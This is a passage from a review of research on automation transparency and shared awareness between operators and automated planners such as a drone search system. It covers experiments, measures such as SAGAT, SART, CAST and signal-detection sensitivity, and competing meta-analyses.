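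The second experiment, with 88 new students, removed the preview and the varying penalties. Each fixed level had its own block of 50 missions. In the block with a choice, students started at low transparency and could switch to high at any time with one click, which they did on 43% of missions. As in the first experiment, having the choice made them no better at telling good advice from bad than either fixed level did. The extra workload did not reappear, and trust was higher than with fixed low transparency.

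The results justify caution about relying on choice, but they do not show that choice is useless. Fixed high transparency did not significantly improve the students' ability to tell good advice from bad in either experiment, so there may have been little benefit for choice to increase. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled the data with four earlier experiments, high transparency did improve that ability, though only by helping people accept correct advice. The second experiment's result was close to this pattern, so the lack of an effect from choice is harder to dismiss there. But the researchers chose their sample size to detect a difference between the fixed levels, so they could have missed a small benefit of choice. Experienced operators might also choose better than students who were still learning the task.

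Tatasciore and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study by Vered and colleagues, in which participants requested high transparency on 68% of trials. Those participants were about as accurate as people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and they decided faster. Stepping through everything takes time, so the faster decisions don't show that requesting information is better than having the full display from the start.

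What people choose may also differ from what they need. *Calibrating Adaptable Automation To Individuals* (Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2018) reached this conclusion about a related choice, how much control operators have over a system's level of automation. Drone operators should therefore be able to open more detail, but the reason for a recall should appear automatically.

### Letting software adjust the display

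Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a controller that varies transparency according to its estimates of a person's trust and workload. They tested it on a simulated search for gunmen. In each mission, a participant searched 15 buildings, half of which contained gunmen on average. Before the participant entered each building, a robot that was right 70% of the time recommended light or heavy armour, and the participant chose which to wear. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds.

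At low transparency, the robot recommended the armour and reported whether it had detected gunmen. Medium transparency added a bar showing the level of danger it had sensed, and high transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building. Akash and colleagues built their model from the data of 196 online participants, who completed one mission at each level.

The model is a partially observable Markov decision process that treats trust and workload as hidden states, each either low or high. The controller infers these states from whether the person follows the recommendation and how long they take to respond. Akash and colleagues assume that trust affects only whether the person follows the recommendation and that workload affects only response time.

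The model predicts how the person's state will change. The prediction depends on the current state, which armour the robot recommends, whether the robot's previous recommendation was right, and the transparency level.

Second, it corrects the prediction after observing the response:

b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′, a) Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b(s) is the probability that the person was in state s, and b′(s′) is the updated probability that they are now in state s′. a stands for the recommendation, previous experience and transparency level, and o for the person's response. The sum is the prediction from the first step. Multiplying it by the probability of the observed response gives more weight to states that would explain that response. The results are scaled to add up to 1.

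Suppose the prediction gives an 85% chance that the person's trust is high, and the person then rejects the recommendation. In the fitted model, people reject recommendations about 2% of the time when trust is high and 99.7% of the time when it is low. The estimated chance of high trust therefore falls to about 11% after one rejection. So "trust" in this model means little more than having just followed the advice, although a person can trust a robot and still reject one recommendation for good reason.

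Third, the model scores the possible outcomes:

R = ζR_T + (1 − ζ)R_W

R_T is minus the expected number of seconds that the armour choice will add, and R_W is minus the expected response time. The designer sets the weight ζ between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more importance to choosing the right armour.

Fourth, the controller selects the transparency level with the best expected score over the current and future buildings, giving later buildings less weight. An exact calculation could become impractical with more states and actions, so Akash and colleagues used an approximation that treats the person's state as fully known after the next step.

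The penalties explain much of the controller's behaviour. When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice adds 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, while wearing heavy armour always adds 7. Someone who trusts the robot too much will therefore lose time unless more information helps them see when it is wrong. With ζ at 0.91 or 0.95, the controller uses high transparency when it estimates that trust is very likely to be high. With ζ at 0.5, it never uses high transparency because the thermal images take too long to examine.

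Akash and colleagues tested these three settings with two further groups, of 100 and 97 participants. Among the fixed levels, high transparency produced the best armour choices, while low and medium produced faster responses. Results for all three adaptive settings fell between those for fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures. The setting with ζ at 0.91 led to better choices than fixed medium transparency, but slower responses.

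The controller therefore lets designers adjust the balance between accuracy and speed, but the experiment doesn't show that it worked because of its estimates of trust and workload. Comparing it with a display that switched between transparency levels equally often but at random would help test this. Akash and colleagues also acknowledge that they built the model from missions with fixed transparency, so it doesn't account for how rapid changes in the display might affect people.

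Automatic adjustment raises another problem under the shared-awareness definition, because the controller acts on an estimate of the operator's state that the operator cannot correct unless the display shows it. An operator who rejected a recommendation because of a radio report could see the display change for no apparent reason. If the drone planner shortened its messages whenever it estimated that the operator was overloaded, the operator might think the planner had no reason for a recall. The planner should therefore always display the reason and indicate when it has left out other details.

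## Measuring transparency under each definition

Under the property definition, an assessor measures transparency by examining the system and treats the operator's awareness as something transparency may improve. Under the shared-awareness definition, the assessor checks what correct information the operator and the machine have in common, and treats the display as one way of producing that shared information. The operator's answers to questions about drone 2 could therefore be a result of transparency under the first definition and part of it under the second.

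Published experiments mostly follow the property definition. Researchers set transparency by putting more or less information on the screen, then measure what changes. Van de Merwe and colleagues built this definition into their review, which covers 17 experiments that compared degrees of transparency and reported awareness, workload or performance as outcomes. Eight used the SAT model to design displays. Only one used Lyons's model, also to design a display, for an automated car.

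| Instrument | Under the property definition | Under the shared-awareness definition |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the display against a list | Measures transparency in part | Checks one means of achieving transparency |
| SAGAT: questions during a pause in the task | Measures a result, the operator's awareness | Measures the operator's side of transparency |
| SART: operators rate their own awareness | Measures how aware operators feel | Gives weak evidence of transparency |
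| Trust scales and reliance accuracy | Measure possible effects | Measure possible effects |
| CAST: the team's response to an unexpected event | Measures a result, coordination | Measures whether the exchange works |

### Inspecting the display

Inspection starts with a list of what the operator needs for each decision. The assessor checks that every item is on the display, is legible and matches the value the planner acted on. Suppose the list for the drones has ten items, including drone 2's charge, the reason for its recall and the ground left unsearched. The display shows all ten, so it scores 10/10.

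This method takes little effort and is repeatable, and an assessor can use it before the system has a crew. The levels in IEEE 7001 are a coarser form of it. But the score depends on how the list is chosen, and a supplier who lists only what the software can already display will get full marks. Every item also has the same weight, and extra items on the screen never lower the score, so a cluttered screen can score as high as a clear one. An assessor can partly correct for this by also counting items on the screen that aren't on the list.

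### Asking the operator

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what operators know. The assessor runs a simulation, freezes it at moments the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks questions. These can cover all three of Endsley's levels:

- How much charge does drone 2 have?
- Why did it leave its sector?
- Which ground will go unsearched?

The assessor then marks the answers against the simulator's record and restarts the task. *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams* (Saner, Bolstad and colleagues, 2009) defends SAGAT because it compares people's answers with what is actually happening, and cites validation studies in aviation, power plants and military operations.

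The main drawback of these probes is that they interrupt the task. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of 51 publications, points out that they yield snapshots and are poorly suited to following a team's awareness continuously. A real search also can't be paused for them. Testing only at the end doesn't solve the problem, because awareness changes during the task. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023), a proposed framework for people working with AI, rejects a single test after the task as a reliable measure of a team's awareness.

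Blanking the screens also makes the test partly a test of memory. According to *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018), operators keep as little as possible in their heads and rely on their surroundings for the rest. An operator who can't recall drone 3's charge, but could find it on the screen in a second, would get that question wrong. The assessor can instead ask questions during the task, with the screens on, and time the answers. This avoids penalising operators who know where to look, but each question adds to their work and may draw their attention to something they had missed.

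Suppose the drone operator answers six of ten SAGAT questions correctly. Under the property definition, a display that scored 10/10 on inspection has produced awareness of only 6/10. A trial with representative operators can also help show whether the display is understandable. If the assessor uses the trial this way, they need separate evidence that transparency improves awareness, because using the same answers for both would be circular.

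The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks operators to rate themselves, usually just after the task. In its short form, they rate the demand on their attention, the supply of attention they had available and their understanding of the situation. The score is:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

SART mixes awareness with workload. On scales from 1 to 7, an operator who rates understanding at 6, demand at 5 and supply at 4 scores 6 − (5 − 4) = 5. If demand falls to 3 on a quieter flight, the score rises to 7, although the operator understands no more than before.

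More fundamentally, people can't report what they don't know they missed. An operator who is wrongly sure that drone 2 left because of a motor fault may still rate their understanding at 7. SART is still useful because it takes a minute and works after a real flight. In a simulator, SART and SAGAT together can also identify operators who are confident but wrong.

### Agreement and accuracy

Under the shared-awareness definition, the operator's score of 6/10 is only half the measurement. The assessor must also read the planner's stored values at the moment of the freeze and score them against the same record. The questions should cover only what both the operator and the planner need for the task. The operator doesn't need to know the voltage of each battery cell, so not knowing it shouldn't lower the team's score.

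Suppose the planner has eight of the ten answers right, and that both are right on five. Saner and colleagues describe five possible outcomes when an assessor compares two sets of answers, a scheme they take from Jones and Endsley. Applied to the drones, it gives the following:

| Outcome | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 5 | Drone 2 is flying back to base |
| Only the operator right | 1 | The operator knows the hikers were last seen in sector 2, but the planner has sector 1 |
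| Only the planner right | 3 | The planner has drone 3's charge as 48%, but the operator thinks it is 70% |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 1 | Both have a strong headwind, but the wind has dropped |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 0 | |

The operator and the planner give the same answer to six of the ten questions. They are both right on five and both wrong on the one about the wind. Agreement is therefore 6/10, while correct shared awareness is 5/10. Jones and Endsley would call the mistake about the wind shared but inaccurate awareness. Saner and colleagues count awareness as shared only if it is also correct, and the shared-awareness definition used here has the same requirement.

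The one-point gap matters because the wind was the reason for recalling drone 2. The operator and the planner make the same mistake about the wind, so neither can correct the other, and the recall looks justified to the operator. If they had differed about the wind, the operator would have had a reason to check it.

Agreement can rise while the team gets worse at catching mistakes. If the operator adopted all the planner's answers, agreement would reach 10/10 and correct shared awareness 8/10. But the operator would no longer know where the hikers were last seen, the one question the operator had right and the planner had wrong. The assessor should therefore report each individual score, the errors, and the overlap.

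A score of 5/10 also doesn't show that the exchange between operator and planner had any effect. If one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on about 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of questions without communicating. The problem is worse with yes-or-no questions, because two people who guess at random will agree half the time. To attribute any of the score to the exchange, the assessor needs a comparison, such as scores before and after a briefing.

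Errors also differ in importance. Saner and colleagues give the example of a driver with generally good awareness who fails to notice the one vehicle on a collision course. The assessor can mark some questions as critical before the test and report errors on them separately.

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016), a report on crews flying a simulated drone, separated agreement from accuracy in another way. In one of its experiments, people rated how closely pairs of terms such as "altitude" and "zoom" were related, and software turned each person's ratings into a network. The researchers compared the networks with one another to score similarity, and with a reference network to score accuracy. This method measures people's general understanding of the task, whereas SAGAT measures what they know at a given moment. The National Academies committee considers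 such mental models difficult to measure objectively and the research behind measures of situation awareness better developed.

Some researchers object to any score assembled from individual answers. The ATSA framework treats a team's awareness as a property of the whole system that assessors can't measure in separate pieces. In *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) go further and argue that intelligent autonomous systems cannot generate shared awareness with people at all, partly because the systems can't reason about what would have happened otherwise. If they are right, 5/10 measures only matching information. That is still worth knowing, and it is all that the functional version of the definition requires. Their argument is also too general to settle what a particular system can do. The drone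 planner, for example, can calculate what would happen if drone 2 stayed in its sector, and an assessor can check the answer.

### Trust and reliance

Trust questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements about the automation. Tatasciore and colleagues, in their study of automation that reported its confidence, used six statements rated from 1 to 5. The software was right 75% of the time. Assessing calibration means comparing trust with the software's accuracy, but the two are on different scales. An average rating of 3.75 out of 5 doesn't mean that someone expects the software to be right 75% of the time. A clearer method is to ask the operator how many of the planner's next 20 recommendations will be right, and then count how many are.

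Ratings can also depend partly on what people believe about their partner, even when the partner's behaviour doesn't change. In an experiment by Cooke and colleagues, every crew had a human pilot, but the researchers told half the crews that the pilot was synthetic. People in those crews rated the pilot as a better team member and were keener to work with the same pilot again. Josten describes a later experiment by Schelble and colleagues that also used human partners. People who believed their partner was an AI rated the team's shared understanding lower, although this belief did not significantly affect the measured similarity of their mental models.

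An operator who knows exactly how reliable a planner is overall may still not know which recommendations to reject. If the planner is right 75% of the time, an operator who accepts 75% of its recommendations at random has an acceptance rate that matches its reliability, but accepts wrong advice at the same rate as correct advice. Measuring reliance accuracy avoids this problem by scoring responses to correct and wrong advice separately.

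Suppose the planner recommends recalls and the operator accepts or rejects each one. With the old display, the operator accepts 90% of correct recommendations and 60% of wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which researchers use to study how well people tell two kinds of case apart, summarises this as sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the proportion of correct advice the operator accepts, and F is the proportion of wrong advice the operator accepts. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, higher proportions become positive, and lower ones become negative. Here z(0.9) is 1.282 and z(0.6) is 0.253, so d′ is about 1.03. An operator who accepted correct and wrong advice equally often would have a d′ of 0.

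With a new display, the operator still accepts 90% of correct recommendations but only 30% of wrong ones. Since z(0.3) is −0.524, d′ rises to 1.282 + 0.524, or about 1.81.

Greater suspicion alone could not have produced this change. An operator who becomes more suspicious without getting better at spotting errors rejects more advice of both kinds. To get acceptance of wrong advice down to 30% with d′ still at 1.03, the operator would have to accept only about 69% of correct advice. A second measure, c, captures this general readiness to accept:

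c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means a leaning towards acceptance.

| Operator | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old display | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Old display, more suspicious | 69% | 30% | 1.03 | 0.01 |
| New display | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |

With the new display, the operator is also less ready to accept advice in general, since c has moved towards 0. But a change in c cannot raise d′, so the operator must also be better at telling good advice from bad. A trust questionnaire could not separate these two changes.

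In Tatasciore and colleagues' data, participants relied less on low-confidence advice. This changed their response bias (c) but not their sensitivity (d′), so they had become more cautious but not more discerning.

The calculation needs enough cases of wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues included 25 wrong recommendations in each block of 100 missions. If a real planner were wrong once in 50 recalls, an assessor would need about 500 recalls to collect ten errors, and the difference between 60% and 30% would then be only three decisions. A simulator trial can include more errors, but operators who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be in service. The formula also can't be used at 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore replaced 0% with 0.5 divided by the number of cases, and adjusted 100% in the same way.

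The errors have to be realistic too. In some of Tatasciore and colleagues' missions, the software made a visible mistake that didn't affect its choice of vehicle, so participants could not succeed by rejecting advice whenever they saw a mistake. A drone trial could include recalls that are correct but give a slightly wrong landing time.

High sensitivity is good evidence that operators can use the planner well, but it doesn't show how they do so. An operator may reject a bad recall because the display exposed the error or because a colleague radioed that the wind had dropped. Testing comparable operators on the same cases with both displays helps distinguish between these explanations.

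### Responding to the unexpected

Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST) measures how a team responds to a disruption. The assessor introduces a "roadblock", such as a new target or a failed radio channel, and observers record who notices it, who passes the information on, who acts and whether the team overcomes it. A team scores well if the members it needs, and only those members, notice the change and respond in time.

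In the drone example, a coordinator might radio the operator that a rescue helicopter is about to enter sector 1. The operator should enter this in the system, and the planner should move drone 1 and reassign its area. Suppose the operator instead steers drone 1 away by hand without telling the planner, so the planner sends it back. The operator might have answered every SAGAT question about the helicopter correctly, but CAST would record that the information never reached the planner.

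CAST is therefore closer than SAGAT to the version of the shared-awareness definition that treats transparency as an exchange. The 2018 review of aviation measures lists two further advantages: CAST doesn't interrupt the task, and it can help diagnose where coordination fails. However, CAST covers only the team's response to roadblocks and, according to *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, misses what happens within each cycle of coordination. A team may also fail because it lacks the skill to respond, even though everyone understands the problem.

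Cooke and colleagues tested three-person crews of a pilot, a navigator and a photographer, who communicated by text. Thirty crews flew five missions of up to 40 minutes each. Some crews had a synthetic pilot, some had a novice human pilot, and some had an experimenter who acted as an expert pilot and made sure information reached the right people on time. The researchers scored whether crews overcame the roadblocks, but they did not score the full CAST record.

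Crews with the expert did best, with odds of overcoming a roadblock about 4.2 times those of novice crews. Crews with the synthetic pilot overcame fewer roadblocks than novice crews, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.194). The lack of significance is only weak evidence that the two performed equally. The reported ratios imply that the odds were about 40% lower with the synthetic pilot, which could be a real difference, but there were too few crews to establish it.

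Josten reports a clearer deficit, citing a 2019 paper by Demir and colleagues in which teams of humans and machines scored significantly lower on CAST. He attributes this to synthetic agents' failure to anticipate and coordinate, especially at roadblocks. The scoring may explain the different results, since two crews could overcome a roadblock equally often while one coordinates much less well. Lyons and colleagues describe a study in the same simulation in which synthetic teammates responded to changes more slowly than people did, which also suggests a problem with coordination.

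These results come from a synthetic pilot that was a hand-built model of human cognition. In the 2016 experiment, its teammates had to follow a message template because it could not handle the range of ordinary phrasing, and technical faults left it unresponsive for four whole missions. Current language models handle free text far better, so the deficit may not carry over to an agent built on one. Such an agent might still fail to volunteer information at the right moment, which CAST could help test.

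For routine work between roadblocks, Cooke and colleagues used a score based on timing:

κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

I is when the navigator sends information about a target, N is when the pilot and photographer negotiate height and speed, and F is when the photographer confirms a good picture. If these happen at 0, 60 and 120 seconds, κ is 120/60 = 2. A value below 1 means that the information arrived after the negotiation it should have informed. Like CAST, the score records behaviour but doesn't measure what anyone understood.

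Josten proposes a stricter test of when communication counts as evidence of a team's thinking. The message must contain information relevant to the task, someone must take it up, and it must contribute to a change in the team's understanding, plan or coordination. By this test, the fact that a planner sends 50 messages an hour is not evidence in itself, but a message counts if the operator reads it and reassigns a drone because of it.

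### Shared intent and the machine's information about the operator

In 2000, CNA's *Defining and measuring shared situational awareness* found no generally accepted, objective way to measure awareness in individuals or groups. Researchers have since made progress on measuring awareness, but they still have no standard methods for teams. The 2025 survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* notes that there are no clear guidelines for measuring team awareness consistently across tasks. Josten's overview from October 2026 sorts the available measures into six families, none of which is specifically about shared intent or the accuracy of a machine's information about its operator.

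Shared intent is hard to measure because different goals can lead to the same action, as when the planner searched sector 2 first only because it was nearest. An assessor must create cases where the goals conflict, for example by moving the base so that sector 3 is nearest. The operator states which sector should come first and predicts which one the planner will choose. If the operator wants sector 2 first but correctly predicts that the planner will choose sector 3, the operator understands the planner's intent but doesn't share it. The assessor should report the two results separately because a good display could improve the prediction without changing the planner's goal.

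Recent work covers parts of this problem. Josten describes a 2025 prototype by Törmä and colleagues that gives a ship's master and a remote pilot a common three-dimensional view of the planned route. He reports that it improved shared awareness by clarifying navigational intent, but both parties were people. The robot arm that Belsare and colleagues studied in 2026 offers a closer measure of how well a machine identifies a person's intent, because its software holds a confidence value for every object the person might want. Researchers can tell the person which object to pick up, then check how soon and how often the software gives that object the highest value. This works for a single reach with a few possible targets, but a drone operator's aims are harder to list and may change during the flight.

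The machine's information about the operator's condition is even harder to check. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* argues that autonomous agents need to maintain a model of their human teammates' state, and Midwood specifies usable models of a pilot's intent, attention, workload and capacity. The assessor can compare a stored priority with what the operator says it should be, but has no equally reliable reference for workload, because self-ratings are subjective and heart rate or pupil size may change for other reasons.

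Better performance doesn't validate the machine's estimate either, because the changes it triggers might help whenever they are made. As with Akash and colleagues' controller, a comparison with randomly timed changes would help test this. An assessor can also vary the operator's workload, say by adding a fourth drone, and check whether the planner's estimate changes too. That would test whether the estimate responds to large changes in workload, but not whether it is right about a particular operator at a particular moment.

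## What the experiments show

Most transparency experiments test the property definition by comparing displays that show different amounts of information. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments from papers on safety-critical fields published between 2000 and January 2021. They screened 1,575 papers, and the oldest one they kept dates from 2014.

The one experiment based on Lyons's model seems to have used only its robot-to-human part. The display showed drivers when the car's automated mode was available, what the car was doing and why, and what it had detected, but van de Merwe and colleagues describe no feature that gave the car information about the driver. They found no experiment on coactive design.

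Twelve experiments used non-experts, typically students or local residents. Four used people with relevant experience: nuclear operators in one, airline pilots in another, and car drivers in two. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. A student new to an agent has more to learn from its display than a crew that has worked with it for a year, so these results may overstate the benefit of transparency to experienced operators. They could also understate it, since an expert can make more use of a technical explanation.

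### What the reviews conclude

Van de Merwe and colleagues compared the experiments without combining them statistically, because many papers reported too little data. They grouped them by what the operator had to do:

- Answering proposals (six experiments): operators judged an agent's suggestions, such as which vehicle to send on a search. Three of the four experiments that assessed correct acceptance and rejection found an improvement with more transparency. None found a change in workload. Decisions became slower in one experiment, faster in two and neither in another.
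- Supervising (five experiments): operators watched the automation and stepped in when necessary. Awareness and performance mostly improved, and workload mostly fell.
- Watching only (six experiments): the results were unclear. Participants had no part in controlling the automation, so few of these experiments measured performance.

Some of the apparent benefits are ambiguous. In one experiment, airline pilots used a planning system to divert simulated flights, and they checked its proposals less when it was more transparent. Less checking saves time if the display already gave them the information they needed, but it could also mean they had become complacent.

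A much larger review gives a more favourable picture. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, averaged effect sizes, which put the results of different experiments on one scale. The most common effect size is Cohen's d:

d = (M_T − M_C) / s

M_T is the average score with the more transparent display, M_C is the average with the comparison display, and s is the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

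In a master's thesis, *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) summarises the average effects that Sargent and colleagues found. Transparency increased trust by 0.81 and dependence (how often people follow the automation) by 0.45, and it reduced errors by 0.99. If these are standardised differences such as Cohen's d, the effects on trust and errors are large.

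Transparency reduced errors by 1.02 in routine work but by only 0.44 when people had to recover from an automation failure. It also increased dependence on the automation, by 0.22 in routine work and 0.92 in failure recovery. Depending more on automation that has just failed is not obviously an improvement, and the automation conundrum means that people most need help when recovering from a failure.

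The third synthesis is the most sceptical. For her 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance (*How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*). She pooled ten studies in one analysis, and states in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that it does not support the claim that transparency improves task performance on average in comparable studies.

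| Review | Evidence | Method | Conclusion about performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 experiments | Narrative comparison by type of task | Usually better when operators answer proposals or supervise |
| Sargent and colleagues | 81 studies | Average effect sizes | Fewer errors, especially in routine work |
| Rajabiyazdi | 46 eligible experiments, ten of them pooled in one analysis | Average effect size for comparable studies | No reliable average gain |

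### Why the reviews disagree

Part of the explanation is that the experimenters did different things and called them all transparency. On one slide of her presentation, Rajabiyazdi asks whether we are "comparing apples to bananas". To make the comparisons fairer, she sorted them by whether the more transparent display added one, two, or more than two types of information.

Even the group that added one type of information is mixed, because it includes displays that went from no types to one and displays that went from two to three. For the drone planner, this group would include both adding a battery reading to a blank screen and adding a confidence value to a crowded one. An operator might welcome the battery reading but ignore the confidence value.

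Rajabiyazdi allowed for such differences by using a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from study to study. In the standard version, the average is:

d̄ = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

Here dᵢ is the effect in study i, vᵢ is the uncertainty from its limited sample, and τ² is the variation in the true effect between studies. Large, precise studies get more weight, but the weights become more equal as the true effects vary more.

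The average says little about a new system if the true effects vary widely. Rajabiyazdi therefore also considers a prediction interval, a range likely to contain the true effect in a new, similar study:

d̄ ± t√(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten studies gave an average of 0.3, a standard error of 0.2 and a τ of 0.5. The average could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the studies would neither establish a gain nor rule out a worthwhile one. The prediction interval would run from about −0.9 to 1.5, so a new transparent display might do considerable harm or a great deal of good.

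Rajabiyazdi's result is compatible with the favourable trend in the narrative review by Van de Merwe and colleagues. They mostly considered the direction and statistical significance of each result, and several modest improvements can form a trend without producing a reliable average. Ten studies also give a less precise average than 81. The larger pool has a weakness too, because Rajabiyazdi's comparison of the reviews records no stated basis for how Sargent and colleagues decided which studies were alike.

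All three reviews may also be missing unsuccessful experiments, which researchers are less likely to publish. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed this bias when she presented her results. Van de Merwe and colleagues excluded theses and technical reports, where negative results more often appear. They would also have excluded the two newest studies discussed below, a thesis and an Army report, which were written later.

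Someone designing a particular system can learn more from experiments that resemble it than from any of these averages.

### Nuclear control rooms

Skraaning and Jamieson ran the experiments closest to real operations, testing licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Their first two experiments concerned automation of individual components, such as controllers and protection systems. The transparent version showed automatic activity beside each component on the plant displays, had separate displays for following controllers and programs in detail, and announced what the automation was doing.

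Van de Merwe and colleagues report that these crews responded faster to minor and major upsets. The crews also detected more deviations in the process, came closer to completing procedures such as a start-up sequence, and found the task less complex.

In the first experiment, the feedback identified the failed equipment but not the cause, and awareness did not improve. In the second, crews who heard both what had failed and why rated their awareness higher than crews who heard only what had failed or heard nothing. This favours displaying reasons (SAT level 2), although the measure, SART, records how aware people feel.

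The third experiment used an agent that ran the whole plant through a cold start-up. Without transparency, crews had to infer what the agent was doing from the plant's readings. The transparent condition added two displays that showed the current step, alerts, planned actions and a history of the agent's actions. The extra displays did not improve awareness, workload or goal completion. Crews who had them detected fewer process deviations and verified system information less often.

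This result is a reason for Skraaning and Jamieson's caution about agents, but the third experiment also changed where the information appeared. Much of the component information was on displays the crews already watched, while the agent's information was on separate displays. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays may have drawn attention away from the plant, and that crews may have lacked the capacity to monitor both the plant and the agent. We can't tell from the experiments whether the agent or the layout caused the result, because both changed together. For the drone planner, this is a reason to show the cause of a recall beside the drone on the map rather than in a separate window about the planner.

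### Uninhabited vehicles and a squad robot

Much of the research on agents uses tasks closer to the drone example. In two of the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, participants defended a base with land, air and sea vehicles. An agent proposed plans, and participants chose the best one based on speed, coverage and what each vehicle could do.

Rajabiyazdi cites Mercado and colleagues' 2016 experiment with uninhabited vehicles as evidence that transparency can improve both performance and trust calibration. Skraaning and colleagues are less convinced, noting that its effects on trust appeared only in specific blocks of the data. They also point to experiments by Wright and colleagues in which performance did not follow the trend the SAT model predicts across levels. A supplier therefore can't assume that a level 3 display will outperform a level 2 display.

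Loft and colleagues have since examined whether transparency matters more when the automation is less reliable. Short describes one of these experiments (Gegoff et al., 2024), in which participants received advice on missions with uninhabited vehicles. The advice was right either 65% or 90% of the time. Higher transparency improved accuracy and reduced failures to use the automation when reliability was low, but not when it was high. This makes sense, because when advice is usually right, there are few errors for participants to spot on the display.

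Higher transparency also reduced the loss of trust that came with lower reliability. Participants had good reason to keep using the system if they could now spot bad advice, but their trust had become less well calibrated if the extra detail merely made bad advice look more convincing. The improvement in accuracy supports the first explanation.

Other experiments do not show the same pattern. Short reports that a 2020 study by Hussein and colleagues found that transparency improved trust and performance about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%. In a 2017 study using a simulated coffee factory, Kaltenbach and Dolgov found that transparency widened the difference in trust between more and less reliable automation. The tasks and displays differ too much to tell which feature caused these disagreements.

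Selkowitz and colleagues studied the supply-carrying robot that accompanies an infantry squad. In displays of this kind, level 1 shows the robot's current resources, level 2 shows its priorities as it follows the squad, and level 3 shows the expected effect on its resources. Another version also shows uncertainty. Skraaning and colleagues report that the 2016 experiment improved situation awareness in several of the ways the SAT model predicts and produced compelling results for trust.

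They call the effects on awareness small but print them as η² = 0.6–0.7. η² is the share of the variation in scores that the experimental condition accounts for. By the usual benchmarks, 0.01 is small, 0.06 moderate and 0.14 large, so 0.6 would be very large. The most likely explanation is a missing zero, which would make the range 0.06–0.07 and the effects moderate. The printed figures are therefore not evidence of a very large benefit.

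Other work with the same robot is less encouraging. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding the factors behind the displayed information did not improve awareness. In another, people looked at each part of the display for longer when it contained more information, which suggests they had more to process.

The result also depends on how awareness is measured. In an experiment on helicopter crews working with uninhabited aircraft, transparency improved awareness scores on SAGAT but not on SART.

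### Displays that disclose data without helping people use it

Rajabiyazdi's own experiment produced no evidence that transparency, in the form of a rationale for a model's advice, improved reliance decisions, trust, task performance or workload. Twenty-four chemical engineering students, advised by a machine-learning model, judged whether a part of a hydraulic system needed replacing immediately, would need replacing later or was fine. To explain the model's advice, one display showed how heavily it had weighted each feature of the data, another showed its decision rules, and a third showed both.

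An experiment of this size could easily miss a modest effect. Even in a simple comparison where all 24 people use both displays, there is an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if its average is at least about 0.6 times its standard deviation across people. The result is good evidence against a large improvement in that task, but weak evidence against a small one.

Short's two experiments were larger and found a harmful effect rather than none. Students advised a school whether to close for snow, with six inches as the cut-off. Each student made 20 decisions using forecasts that were right either 70% or 90% of the time. For half the decisions, the screen also showed the data behind the forecast: icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure, and a map with the storm, the school and the wind direction.

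In the first experiment, with 208 students, the data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, as might happen when the weather itself is unpredictable. Students therefore could not use this extra information to detect errors in the forecast, and those who saw it made significantly less accurate decisions (p < 0.001). None of the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed had reported such a decline in decision accuracy.

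Some of the decline may come from differences between the forecasts. Each condition had its own fixed set of ten. Students made more mistakes on forecasts close to six inches, and the forecasts shown with data were slightly closer to six inches on average. A fairer test would have shown the same forecasts with and without the data.

In the second experiment, with 163 students, the data matched the actual snowfall, so a student who read the icons correctly could now catch every bad forecast. Students with the data followed the forecasts less often, but they were no more accurate (p = 0.29). They evidently rejected some good forecasts too.

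Short attributes this to the ambiguity of the icons. Students had a key explaining what each icon meant, but nobody told them how combinations of icons translated into inches of snow. The display contained the necessary information but didn't help them understand what the forecast should have been. By Chen's definition it was not very transparent, even though it showed more information, so its failure doesn't show that an understandable display would fail.

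In the two experiments, 78% and 84% of students still preferred forecasts that included the data, and most thought those forecasts were more accurate, though they were not. In the second experiment, the data also raised students' final trust by about half a point on a six-point scale when forecasts were right 70% of the time, but made almost no difference when they were right 90% of the time. A supplier who asked drone operators which display they preferred could therefore find that they strongly favor one that does not improve their decisions.

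### A study of Army aviators

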